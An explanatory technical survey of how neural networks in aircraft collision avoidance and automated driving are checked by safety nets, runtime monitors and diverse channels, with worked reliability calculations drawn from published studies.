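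### How a safety net works

A *safety net* is a small table that holds the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. Developers build and use it as follows:

1. Before flight, they run the network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
2. Wherever the two differ, they store the point and the table's advisory in the safety net.
3. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the safety net.
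4. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. If not, it runs the network on the rounded state.

Let T(s) be the table's advisory at grid point s, N(s) the network's, and D the set of points where they differ. The output is

$$A(s) = \begin{cases} T(s) & \text{if } s \in D \\ N(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Outside D the network agrees with the table by definition, so A(s) = T(s) everywhere on the grid. This holds however badly the network is trained, but a network with more errors needs a larger safety net, and one that is wrong at every grid point needs a safety net as large as the original table.

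The network only has to memorise the lookup table, so developers train and test it on the same complete table. Normally they would test it on data it has not seen, to find out whether it has learned a general rule or merely memorised examples.

### The first design

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the space of encounters into boxes with grid points at the corners and compared the network with the table over each box instead of at single points. A box passed if a verification tool could prove that the network issues only advisories the table allows for that box, anywhere inside it. The boxes that failed went into the safety net.

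DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates outer limits on what a network can output, checked the boxes first. If the limits are tight enough, they prove that a box is correct. Otherwise, the box remains undecided. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the undecided boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each type of network, and the solvers took two to three days.

To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. That left 304,000 boxes. Covering every speed in the tables would have taken about 36.8 million. They argued that slower aircraft mostly lead to similar decisions. This argument is plausible but much weaker than the proof for the two fixed speeds.

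Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the two best types of network agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. The networks took up 122 and 218 MB, and their safety nets only 162 and 39 kB. The network sizes are hard to interpret, because Boniol and colleagues put a single network with six layers of 50 nodes at 53 kB, and 45 of those would need only about 2.4 MB. The larger figures presumably include something beyond one set of 45 networks.

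### Which networks need the smallest safety net

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center treated the choice of network as a way to save memory. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Their networks had 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers, with 25 to 200 nodes in each. They tried three activation functions (the rule that each node applies to its result) and two training targets, all the scores or just the best advisory. They trained every combination five times.

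Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes did best. Larger networks gave more variable results without reliably making fewer errors. Training small networks to pick only the best advisory cut the typical number of errors at least tenfold. The simplest activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, did better than two newer ones. Christensen and colleagues think ReLU suits the abrupt boundaries between advisories.

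The table below shows the final designs. The last row is calculated from the number of grid points, assuming a plain list that stores the best advisory at each point in one byte.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 nodes | 9, with 5 layers of 100 nodes |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
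| Size of safety nets | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X, a much larger system, needs. By that comparison, HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. But HCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real system has to handle a wide range of speeds. The final networks also give only the best advisory, so the plain list would do the same job, and it is smaller than either safety-net design.

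Each entry in the VCAS safety net takes about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a 17-byte format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB. They caution that their sizes do not predict those of a certified system, which would have roughly 1.2 billion states in each part of the horizontal table. The experiment shows that the method gives correct answers and runs in well under a millisecond on a workstation, but not yet that a network uses less memory than a simpler way of storing the same advisories.

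### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. Suppose the network agrees with the table at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet, and the intruder is 2,600 feet away. If the network received the measured distance, it could output anything, because nobody has checked it at that distance. The rounding in step 3 prevents this, so it has to happen before the system consults either the safety net or the network. The code that does the rounding is therefore part of the trusted channel.

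Rounding the inputs also makes verification simple. Bak and Tran explain that it replaces a proof about infinitely many input values with a finite number of network runs, and that it works for a network of any size or type. The method is limited to systems with few input variables, because the number of runs must be small enough to complete.

The drawback is that rounding changes the system's behaviour. Christensen and colleagues write that the original tables *interpolate*, or blend the scores of neighbouring points (though Boniol and colleagues describe a lookup at the nearest point). Suppose "strong left" scores 10 at 2,000 feet and 4 at 3,000, while "clear of conflict" scores 0 and 5. At 2,600 feet, interpolation gives 6.4 for "strong left" and 3 for "clear of conflict", so the aircraft turns. Rounding to 3,000 feet gives "clear of conflict", so it does not turn. A safety net with rounding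 can therefore match the table at every grid point and still differ from the original system in flight.

The grid spacing determines how much this matters. HCAS stores bearings in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the apparent bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At 5,000 feet, that moves the intruder sideways by about 390 feet, which is large compared with the 500 feet that define a near-collision. Agreement at the grid points cannot establish whether such shifts are safe. That requires analyzing whole encounters, as Bak and Tran did. They could prove a rounded version of the networks safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

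Damour and colleagues' boxes leave no gaps, so their system needs no rounding, but its guarantee is looser in another way. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, and the network must give it. In the rest, the network may give any advisory found at the corners. For example, if the advisory is "strong left" at one corner and "clear of conflict" at another, the network passes even if it answers "clear of conflict" right beside the first corner. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

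### Does the network earn a lower assurance level?

A monitored network can sometimes have a lower assurance level than its monitor. Fenn and colleagues argue that using a safety net does not justify this reduction, because only one channel handles each input. They call this arrangement *input partitioning and selection*. The network, the safety net and the program that chooses between them must all meet the full requirements of the function.

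For a highly critical function, developers have to show that the program always chooses correctly between the table and the network, that the table meets a validated specification, and that the network meets the same specification wherever the system uses it. Fenn and colleagues add that a table good enough to correct the network could in principle replace it. The network is there to save memory and power, so they see the design as mostly serving goals other than safety.

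Christensen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the network can meet the full requirements, because the table is the specification and they have compared the network with it at every valid input. Developers of other networks must estimate how often the network will fail on new inputs, but rounding leaves no new inputs here. On this view, the comparison is itself the verification evidence, including for several of the European aviation regulator's objectives, and even the worst network would be certifiable with a large enough safety net. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, also set out an argument for certifying an ACAS Xu design, based on a draft industry standard, but they warn that the standard is unfinished and the reading of it is their own.

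Both positions can be right. Fenn and colleagues ask for proof that the network is correct wherever the system relies on it, and comparing the network with the complete table provides that proof at the grid points. At those points, the comparison removes errors in the learned function more thoroughly than any monitor could. However, it does not create a second channel, so it does not justify lowering the network's level.

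The lack of a second channel matters most for hardware faults. A bit flip in a stored advisory gives the wrong answer at one grid point, but a flip in a network weight can change the advisory at many points. A comparison made on the ground cannot detect a flip that happens later, so the system still needs protected memory and redundant processing.

The comparison also has to run the final program on the type of processor used in the aircraft, since small rounding differences can reverse the order of two nearly tied advisories. Checking every point is feasible. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, it would take under a minute for HCAS, about half an hour for VCAS, and about seven hours for a part with 1.2 billion states.

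The argument also depends on the table being correct. Boniol and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the networks, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. The properties may be too strict, or the tables may contain mistakes, which a safety net would reproduce exactly.

### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues save memory in a conventional way, by storing the tables as *binary decision diagrams*. Such a diagram works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one of the 30 bits that describe the encounter, and the answers lead to an advisory. Wherever two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. Neighbouring encounters usually need the same advisory, so this removes most of the chart.

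The result reproduces every advisory in the tables. The five diagrams cover the full range of speeds and take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in all. A plain list with one byte per point would need about 90 MB per table. On four small computer boards, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to give an advisory, while the networks took 72 to 514. Developers can also check safety properties directly on a diagram, and a failed check produces the exact encounter that breaks the property.

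This removes much of the case for using a network when there is only one intruder. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one, but the diagrams do not store scores. Adding them would take about 15 more bits per value and make the diagrams much larger. Networks trained to reproduce the scores, like those of Damour and colleagues, could provide them using little memory. But the proof for those networks covers only the choice of advisory for a single intruder, so small errors in the scores could still lead to the wrong choice when the system combines them.

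## Checking what a network perceives

The ACAS Xu tables hold the right answer for every encounter on their grid, but nobody can write such a table for camera images. When a car's network indicates that the road ahead is clear, a checking channel can confirm this only by detecting what is on the road, which is the task that required a network.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) argues that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot be *verifiable*, *tolerant* and *sensitive* at once. A verifiable monitor is small enough for its developers to prove correct. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when there is danger, and a sensitive one prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

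In snow, for example, a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, gets early reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes at any early reflection will stop the car on an empty road. If the monitor brakes only when at least a tenth of the beams return early, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles avoids both errors, but it may be too complicated to prove correct. How far this argument holds depends on how much information the monitor needs.

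### Asking only whether something is there

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In each crash, the system had either failed to detect or disregarded an obstacle in its path (a lorry, a pedestrian, a crash cushion and a white trailer). The paper's monitor therefore checks only whether an obstacle exists. It doesn't need to classify the obstacle, because the car must avoid it whatever it is. It can ignore anything hidden behind a nearer obstacle. It may also underestimate the distance to an obstacle, which only reduces performance, but there must be a firm limit on how much it can overestimate that distance.

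The monitor uses an existing LiDAR program called Depth Clustering. For each pair of neighbouring beams in a vertical column, the program calculates the slope of the line between the points where they land. The slope is 0 degrees on flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. A change of more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next indicates an obstacle. If at least two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. One of the steps must be at least 45 degrees, so the program cannot miss the surface. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the obstacle's height and distance.

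This analysis gives a minimum height that the program is certain to detect at each distance. If regulations state how tall an obstacle must be before a car has to avoid it, the developers can look up the greatest distance D at which detection is certain. The highest safe speed then follows from the braking distance:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(bT)^2 + 2bD} - bT$$

Here b is the braking deceleration and T the delay. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. That corresponds to a D of about 21 metres. With the more cautious values from the earlier braking example, 6 m/s² and 0.3 seconds, the same distance would allow only about 51 km/h.

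They tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to work. The program detected 7,402 of these automatically. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, and concluded that it had missed nothing. No misses in 7,565 independent cases would put the true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500, but the evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicles appear in many successive frames.

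In simulation, the researchers hid an obstacle from the main driving software at various speeds and distances. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of an ideal car that braked from the start, but above it the car collided more often than the ideal one.

The guarantee applies only in clear air and only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, which would reduce a range of 100 metres to 1 metre. The simulated car's lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so at that range the program would have no road surface to compare with and the guarantee would no longer apply.

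The monitor also brakes for objects that are merely close. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces this problem by using a network's lane boundaries. The car brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. In ten runs past an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished once with the original monitor and seven times with the new version, with no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped every time with both versions. In a separate simulator, the monitor could instead send the obstacle's location to the planning software and request a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

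### Evidence that the primary channel must supply

Jackson and colleagues leave the difficult perception to the primary channel but require it to support each proposed action with a *certificate* containing selected LiDAR points. In the full design, the sensor digitally signs each point, so the primary channel can choose which points to send but cannot forge them.

Each point shows that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. To approve driving ahead, the monitor checks that:

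- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points extend to the edges of the lane, and from the top to the bottom of the space the car needs;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are below a fixed limit.

An object within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than the gaps would have blocked at least one of these beams, and that beam's point would have been too close. The certificate therefore proves that there is no such object.

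This solves the snow problem. The primary channel leaves out the points it classifies as snowflakes, and in ordinary snowfall the remaining points are still dense enough. If it misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and leaves out those points too, the certificate has a hole and the monitor rejects it. The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the primary channel identifies snow, so the filter could be a neural network.

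The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the code that prepared the certificates had 2,162. Of those, 2,064 were in general-purpose libraries, but a monitor that filtered snow itself would have needed similar libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and demonstrated it on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. They had not yet built the digital signatures, but in timing tests, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a simple method.

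A tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. If the primary channel fails to assemble a good certificate, the monitor stops the car on an empty road, so the car's availability depends on the primary channel even though its safety does not.

Lane markings need a different certificate, because LiDAR distances do not show where the paint is. The primary channel sends the monitor the image and its proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for bright edges at those positions in the image. It caught several errors in recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, which corrected itself within a few seconds each time. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for real use. The test is also weaker than the LiDAR one, in which no arrangement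 of genuine points can hide a large obstacle. A pair of old markings beside the new ones could pass the lane test.

### Consistency over time

A monitor can check the network's output for contradictions from one image to the next without any perception of its own. For example, a pedestrian who is ten metres away in one image cannot have vanished a tenth of a second later.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a tool that turns written rules of this kind into small monitoring programs. In a demonstration, the YOLOv4 network detected pedestrians in a driving simulator. Once the network had classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the rule required the network to keep detecting it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

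In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of the failures. In one of these failures, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

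The result of 29 out of 31 is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor enforces. In both missed cases, the network had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this because it stores the true identity of each object, but a car on the road has no such record. A pedestrian the network never detects would also leave nothing for the rule to check.

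Rules about time can also tolerate brief errors. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu monitored a network that guides a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Their monitor ignores short dropouts because the steering controller will correct the effects. One of its rules raises an alarm if the heading is more than 10 degrees off for more than 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft with that heading error drifts almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds, so the rule needs to be paired with a faster check on position.

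### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors test whether an input resembles the training data. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys the main methods. One method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images. This network reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Another method records the range of values each neuron in a hidden layer takes during training, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside its range. A third examines how the monitored network spreads its confidence over the possible answers.

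None of these methods is enough alone, according to the survey. Input checks find obvious anomalies but have trouble with subtler ones. Monitoring the hidden layers reveals more but can take a lot of computing power. Output checks are simple, but networks often give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. Many of the tests in the survey used small standard images, such as handwritten digits, which are far easier to interpret than images of a street.

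In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out the more basic problem that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Suppose a network misreads 20 of 100 foggy images and 18 of 900 clear ones. A perfect fog detector would reject all 100 foggy images, 80 of them needlessly, and still miss 18 of the 38 errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

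### Classifiers that may decline to answer

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine ways to build a classifier that can reject its own answer. They include checks on the input, checks on the output, a *safety wrapper* that combines the two, and several ways of combining classifiers. The paper tests all but two: watchdog timers, whose results depend on the hardware, and self-checking classifiers, which need confidence measures that common learning methods do not provide.

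The table shows the results for one classifier, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), inside a safety wrapper. The test data included kinds of attack or fault missing from the training data.

| Task | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
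| Detecting leaks in metro trains | 12.6% | Almost 0% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Detecting software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

The wrapper was almost ideal for the metro data. For network attacks, it removed four-fifths of the errors, but more than half of the answers it rejected were correct. With image classifiers, one wrapper rejected almost 90 per cent of the errors on pictures of facial expressions, but on pictures of flowers, 60 to 70 per cent of the rejections by the wrappers and output checks were unnecessary.

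Simple confidence limits gave inconsistent results. Khokhar and colleagues rejected any answer with a confidence below 80 per cent. A single decision tree always assigns its answers complete confidence, so the limit never rejected any. With logistic regression, the same limit rejected 62 per cent of all answers on the network-attack data.

One design, called *stacking*, corrected some errors instead of only rejecting answers. It feeds the answers and rejections of several classifiers into a final classifier, which learned that a rejection often indicates an anomaly. Khokhar and colleagues note that this works only when there are two possible answers, such as "normal" and "anomaly".

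All these results concern classification, but a driving system must first detect that there is something to classify. The input checks in the experiments were also learned models, so they lack the kind of proof that supports a 32-line monitor.

### Enlarging the boxes

Many networks mark each object with a rectangle, or *bounding box*. A box that is slightly too small can lead a car to pass too close to the object. A simple program can enlarge every box by a fixed factor. If the original errors are limited, the developers can prove that the larger box contains the whole object.

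The usual measure of a box's accuracy is the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. Call the lowest value that the network ever reaches τ. Then no side of the true box can lie outside the predicted box by more than

$$w\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

where w is the width of the predicted box (or its height, for the top and bottom). If τ is 0.8, adding a quarter of the width on each side is enough, so a box 2 metres wide becomes 3 metres wide. If τ is 0.5, the box has to become three times as wide. A 3-metre gap between two parked cars would shrink to 2 metres in the first case and disappear in the second.

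The proof is sound, but it relies on a value of τ that developers can only estimate from tests. It also applies only to objects the network detects, since a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

### Four monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Cofer's taxiing demonstration combines several of these methods. Three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centreline, and a fourth monitor tests whether the camera images resemble the network's training data.

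The system normally uses the GPS estimate. It switches to line detection if GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error, and it uses the inertial sensors only if both are missing. The inertial monitor starts from the last good position and adds up measured accelerations, so its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 2 metres in 20 seconds.

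The system also predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, and can slow or halt it based on that prediction even when its current position is acceptable. Developers used formal specifications to generate the programs that select the monitor and the action, with proofs that the programs are correct.

The fourth monitor only helps decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting. It doesn't stop the aircraft when the images look unfamiliar. This is a sensible use of a detector that cannot tell whether the network is wrong, because the position monitors are still running if the detector makes a mistake.

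Besides the network trained only on morning images, the team tested one trained only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors again intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates of missed detections or needless stops for either test.

### Measuring a monitor and counting its false alarms

Evaluating a monitor requires at least three figures: the share of dangerous errors it catches, the number of false alarms per hour, and the delay before it reacts. The first is hard to measure because dangerous errors are rare. Even if FAME's 31 failures were a fair sample, catching 29 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 79 to 98 per cent.

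A false-alarm rate that is very low per check can still be unacceptable per hour. Suppose a monitor checks an output ten times a second and wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000 safe outputs. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises 3.6 false alarms in that time. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms for every real danger.

The obvious remedy is to act only after several rejections in a row. The table shows the effect for a car travelling at 30 metres per second. The third column assumes that 3.6 episodes of false rejection begin each hour, and that each false rejection has a 50 per cent chance of being repeated at the next check. The last column assumes that there is time for five checks, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting a real obstacle.

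| Rejections required | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, repeated errors | Minimum added delay | Extra distance | Real obstacle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | None | None | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 1.8 | 0.1 s | 3 m | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.00000004 | 0.9 | 0.2 s | 6 m | 12.5% |

If errors are independent, requiring two rejections practically eliminates false alarms. But a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably look like one in the next, so the third column is more realistic. In that column, requiring three rejections removes only three-quarters of the false alarms, and the car misses one real obstacle in eight.

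Showing that false alarms are rare takes a long test. As a rule of thumb, if none occur in n hours, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per hour. To show a rate below one false alarm per 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without any. FAME had no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so by the same rule its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 runs.

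### Separate sensors or shared ones

Engineers disagree about whether the monitor should have its own simple sensor or share the primary channel's better ones, as Jha, Rushby and Shankar propose in model-centred assurance. A separate sensor's data may be simple enough for a verified program to interpret.

The disagreement is partly about how much information the monitor needs. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid collisions without identifying the obstacles. Ferreira and colleagues object that an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and that a simple laser sensor cannot distinguish the two. A monitor with only that sensor has to stop the car for both. Both arguments are correct, but Bansal and colleagues are concerned with safety, while Ferreira and colleagues also want to keep the car usable.

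A poor sensor also forces a monitor to refuse many safe actions, because the monitor cannot distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Sharing a sensor with the network may provide the missing detail, but then one fault can mislead both channels. In *Synergistic Simplex*, for example, the network uses a camera and a LiDAR, and the monitor also relies on LiDAR, so the two differ more in how they interpret the data than in where it comes from. The paper assumes that no sensor fails.

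Certified Control compromises by having the monitor use the primary channel's measurements but not its interpretation of them. Jackson and colleagues also suggest a version in which the monitor has its own LiDAR and the primary channel only supplies the locations to check. This would protect against a faulty sensor in the primary channel while keeping the monitor simple. It seems the best option for detecting obstacles, because distance measurements are direct evidence of them. For traffic lights and lane markings, the monitor needs a camera, and a second camera protects against mud on the first but not against fog, which affects both.

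### Can a learned monitor be trusted?

A learned monitor that nothing else checks is already trusted, in the sense that the system depends on it. It is harder to tell whether there is enough evidence to justify that trust. Jackson and colleagues hold that a monitor too complex to verify adds little confidence beyond what a second, different implementation provides, which is less than people often assume.

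One argument for learned monitors is that they can be useful without being nearly perfect. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of a network's errors makes undetected errors a hundred times rarer. By the rule of thumb above, catching about 300 errors without missing any would support that figure. But those errors must represent the ones that will occur on the road, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. A monitor trained on data similar to the network's may also fail on the same images.

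If a learned monitor can only add rejections to those of a verified check, its mistakes cannot let through an output that the verified check would have blocked. They can only cause extra stops, which is acceptable where stopping is safe. The lane detector in *Synergistic Simplex*, however, can cancel braking that the verified obstacle check would have triggered.

To keep the monitor independent, the paper also forbids it from using any processing step that feeds the obstacle detector. In the paper's tests, however, one end-to-end network outputs both the lanes and the obstacles. The paper treats these outputs as independent because neither depends on the other. An error in a part of the network that serves both could still cause the network to miss an obstacle and the monitor to place that obstacle in the wrong lane.

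## Showing that the channels do not fail together

A monitor that fails on the same images as the network adds little protection, however rarely it fails overall. What matters is how often the checking channel misses a dangerous output when the network has just produced one. If the network errs dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the target is one accident in a billion hours, the probability of a miss can be at most

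$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-4}} = 10^{-5}$$

or one dangerous error in 100,000.

Developers can hardly measure such a small figure. By the 3/n rule of thumb, they would have to watch the checking channel catch about 300,000 dangerous errors without a miss. The network would take three billion hours of normal use to make that many errors, which is long enough to demonstrate the accident rate directly. A simulator can provoke errors much faster, but then the developers have to show that the provoked errors resemble the real ones. They therefore also need to argue from the design of the checking channel and search for causes that could make both channels fail.

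### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose that in tests the network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and so does the checking channel. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 1 time in 1,000,000. But suppose 1 obstacle in 100 appears in fog, where each channel misses a tenth of the obstacles, independently of the other, and that neither misses any in clear air. Each channel still misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Because the network misses obstacles only in fog, the checking channel also misses 1 in 10 of the obstacles that the network misses.

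In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

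Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than expected, and on some cases eight failed together. If every program had failed independently on 1 case in 1,000, eight would have failed together about twice in 10¹⁸ cases. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

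Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already modeled this effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program fails on input x. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so θ varies. If θ is the same for both programs, they fail together with probability p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the average failure probability. Joint failures are therefore more common than independence would predict, unless all inputs are equally hard and the variance is zero.

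Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods, which can find different inputs hard. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both channels, and negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the fog example, it accounts for 99 per cent of the joint failures. If the network failed only in fog and the checking channel only in snow, the covariance would cancel the product exactly and they would never fail together. This is the mathematical case for giving the checking channel a different kind of sensor. But developers rarely know how hard each input is for each channel, so they usually cannot calculate the covariance.

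Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, conclude that diversity still helps on average. They point out that Airbus flight-control systems that used diverse software have apparently had no critical failures. But they also conclude that there is very little evidence of how much diversity helps, and that estimating the benefit for a particular system remains very difficult.

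Writing extra versions of a program used to be expensive. Language models have made it cheap, and people have started generating many versions from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions from the same model may well share even more faults than the students' programs did.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail in at most 1 of 1,000 emergencies. The other system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

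They call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that breaks the critical safety requirements, however long it runs. They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so they call it "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of imperfection, p_B. One can think of p_B as the share of programs with at least one critical fault, among all those the same development process might have produced.

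Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The system fails only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect})$$

B's imperfection is a permanent property of the program, the same in fog as in clear air. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore provides no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion. The two events are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied:

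$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; p_A \times p_B$$

The same step would not work with "B fails" in place of "B is imperfect", because a failure of B suggests that the current situation is hard. The argument is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect B as if it failed every time A did.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that defeat both channels, such as a mistake in the shared safety requirements. In their worked case, A fails in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The bound is then

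$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 failure in 50,000 emergencies. If both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, partly because they always have some doubt about such shared causes.

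For a monitor that watches a continuously running function, the bound is a rate:

$$\text{rate of missed dangerous errors} \;\le\; M + F \times P$$

Here F is the rate at which the monitored function errs dangerously, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts the two share. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. With P at 1 in 10,000, the network that errs once in 10,000 hours would cause an accident every 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate. A network that erred once in 100,000 hours would just meet the target if M were negligible.

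Such a network would be far easier to test than the whole system. Supporting its error rate takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, or 300 hours for each car in a fleet of 1,000. Demonstrating the accident rate directly would take the same fleet more than 300 years of continuous driving. The rest of the evidence would come from proofs and reviews of the small monitor. However, even one fault found while assessing the monitor invalidates the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that developers must then replace it entirely.

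### A perfect monitor with the wrong test

The bound covers how well a monitor tests a property, and that property may be a poor sign of danger. For example, the 32-line program in Certified Control could be perfect and still approve a path with a thin pole in it, because its specification allows gaps between the laser points. Littlewood and Rushby say that a property with such gaps is reliable only to some degree, so developers have to estimate how often it fails instead of including it in the claim of perfection.

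Suppose a monitor checks its property perfectly, but the property covers only 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. A network that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours would still cause an accident every million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. For perception, where nobody can write a complete test, the errors that the property misses probably matter much more than bugs in the monitor.

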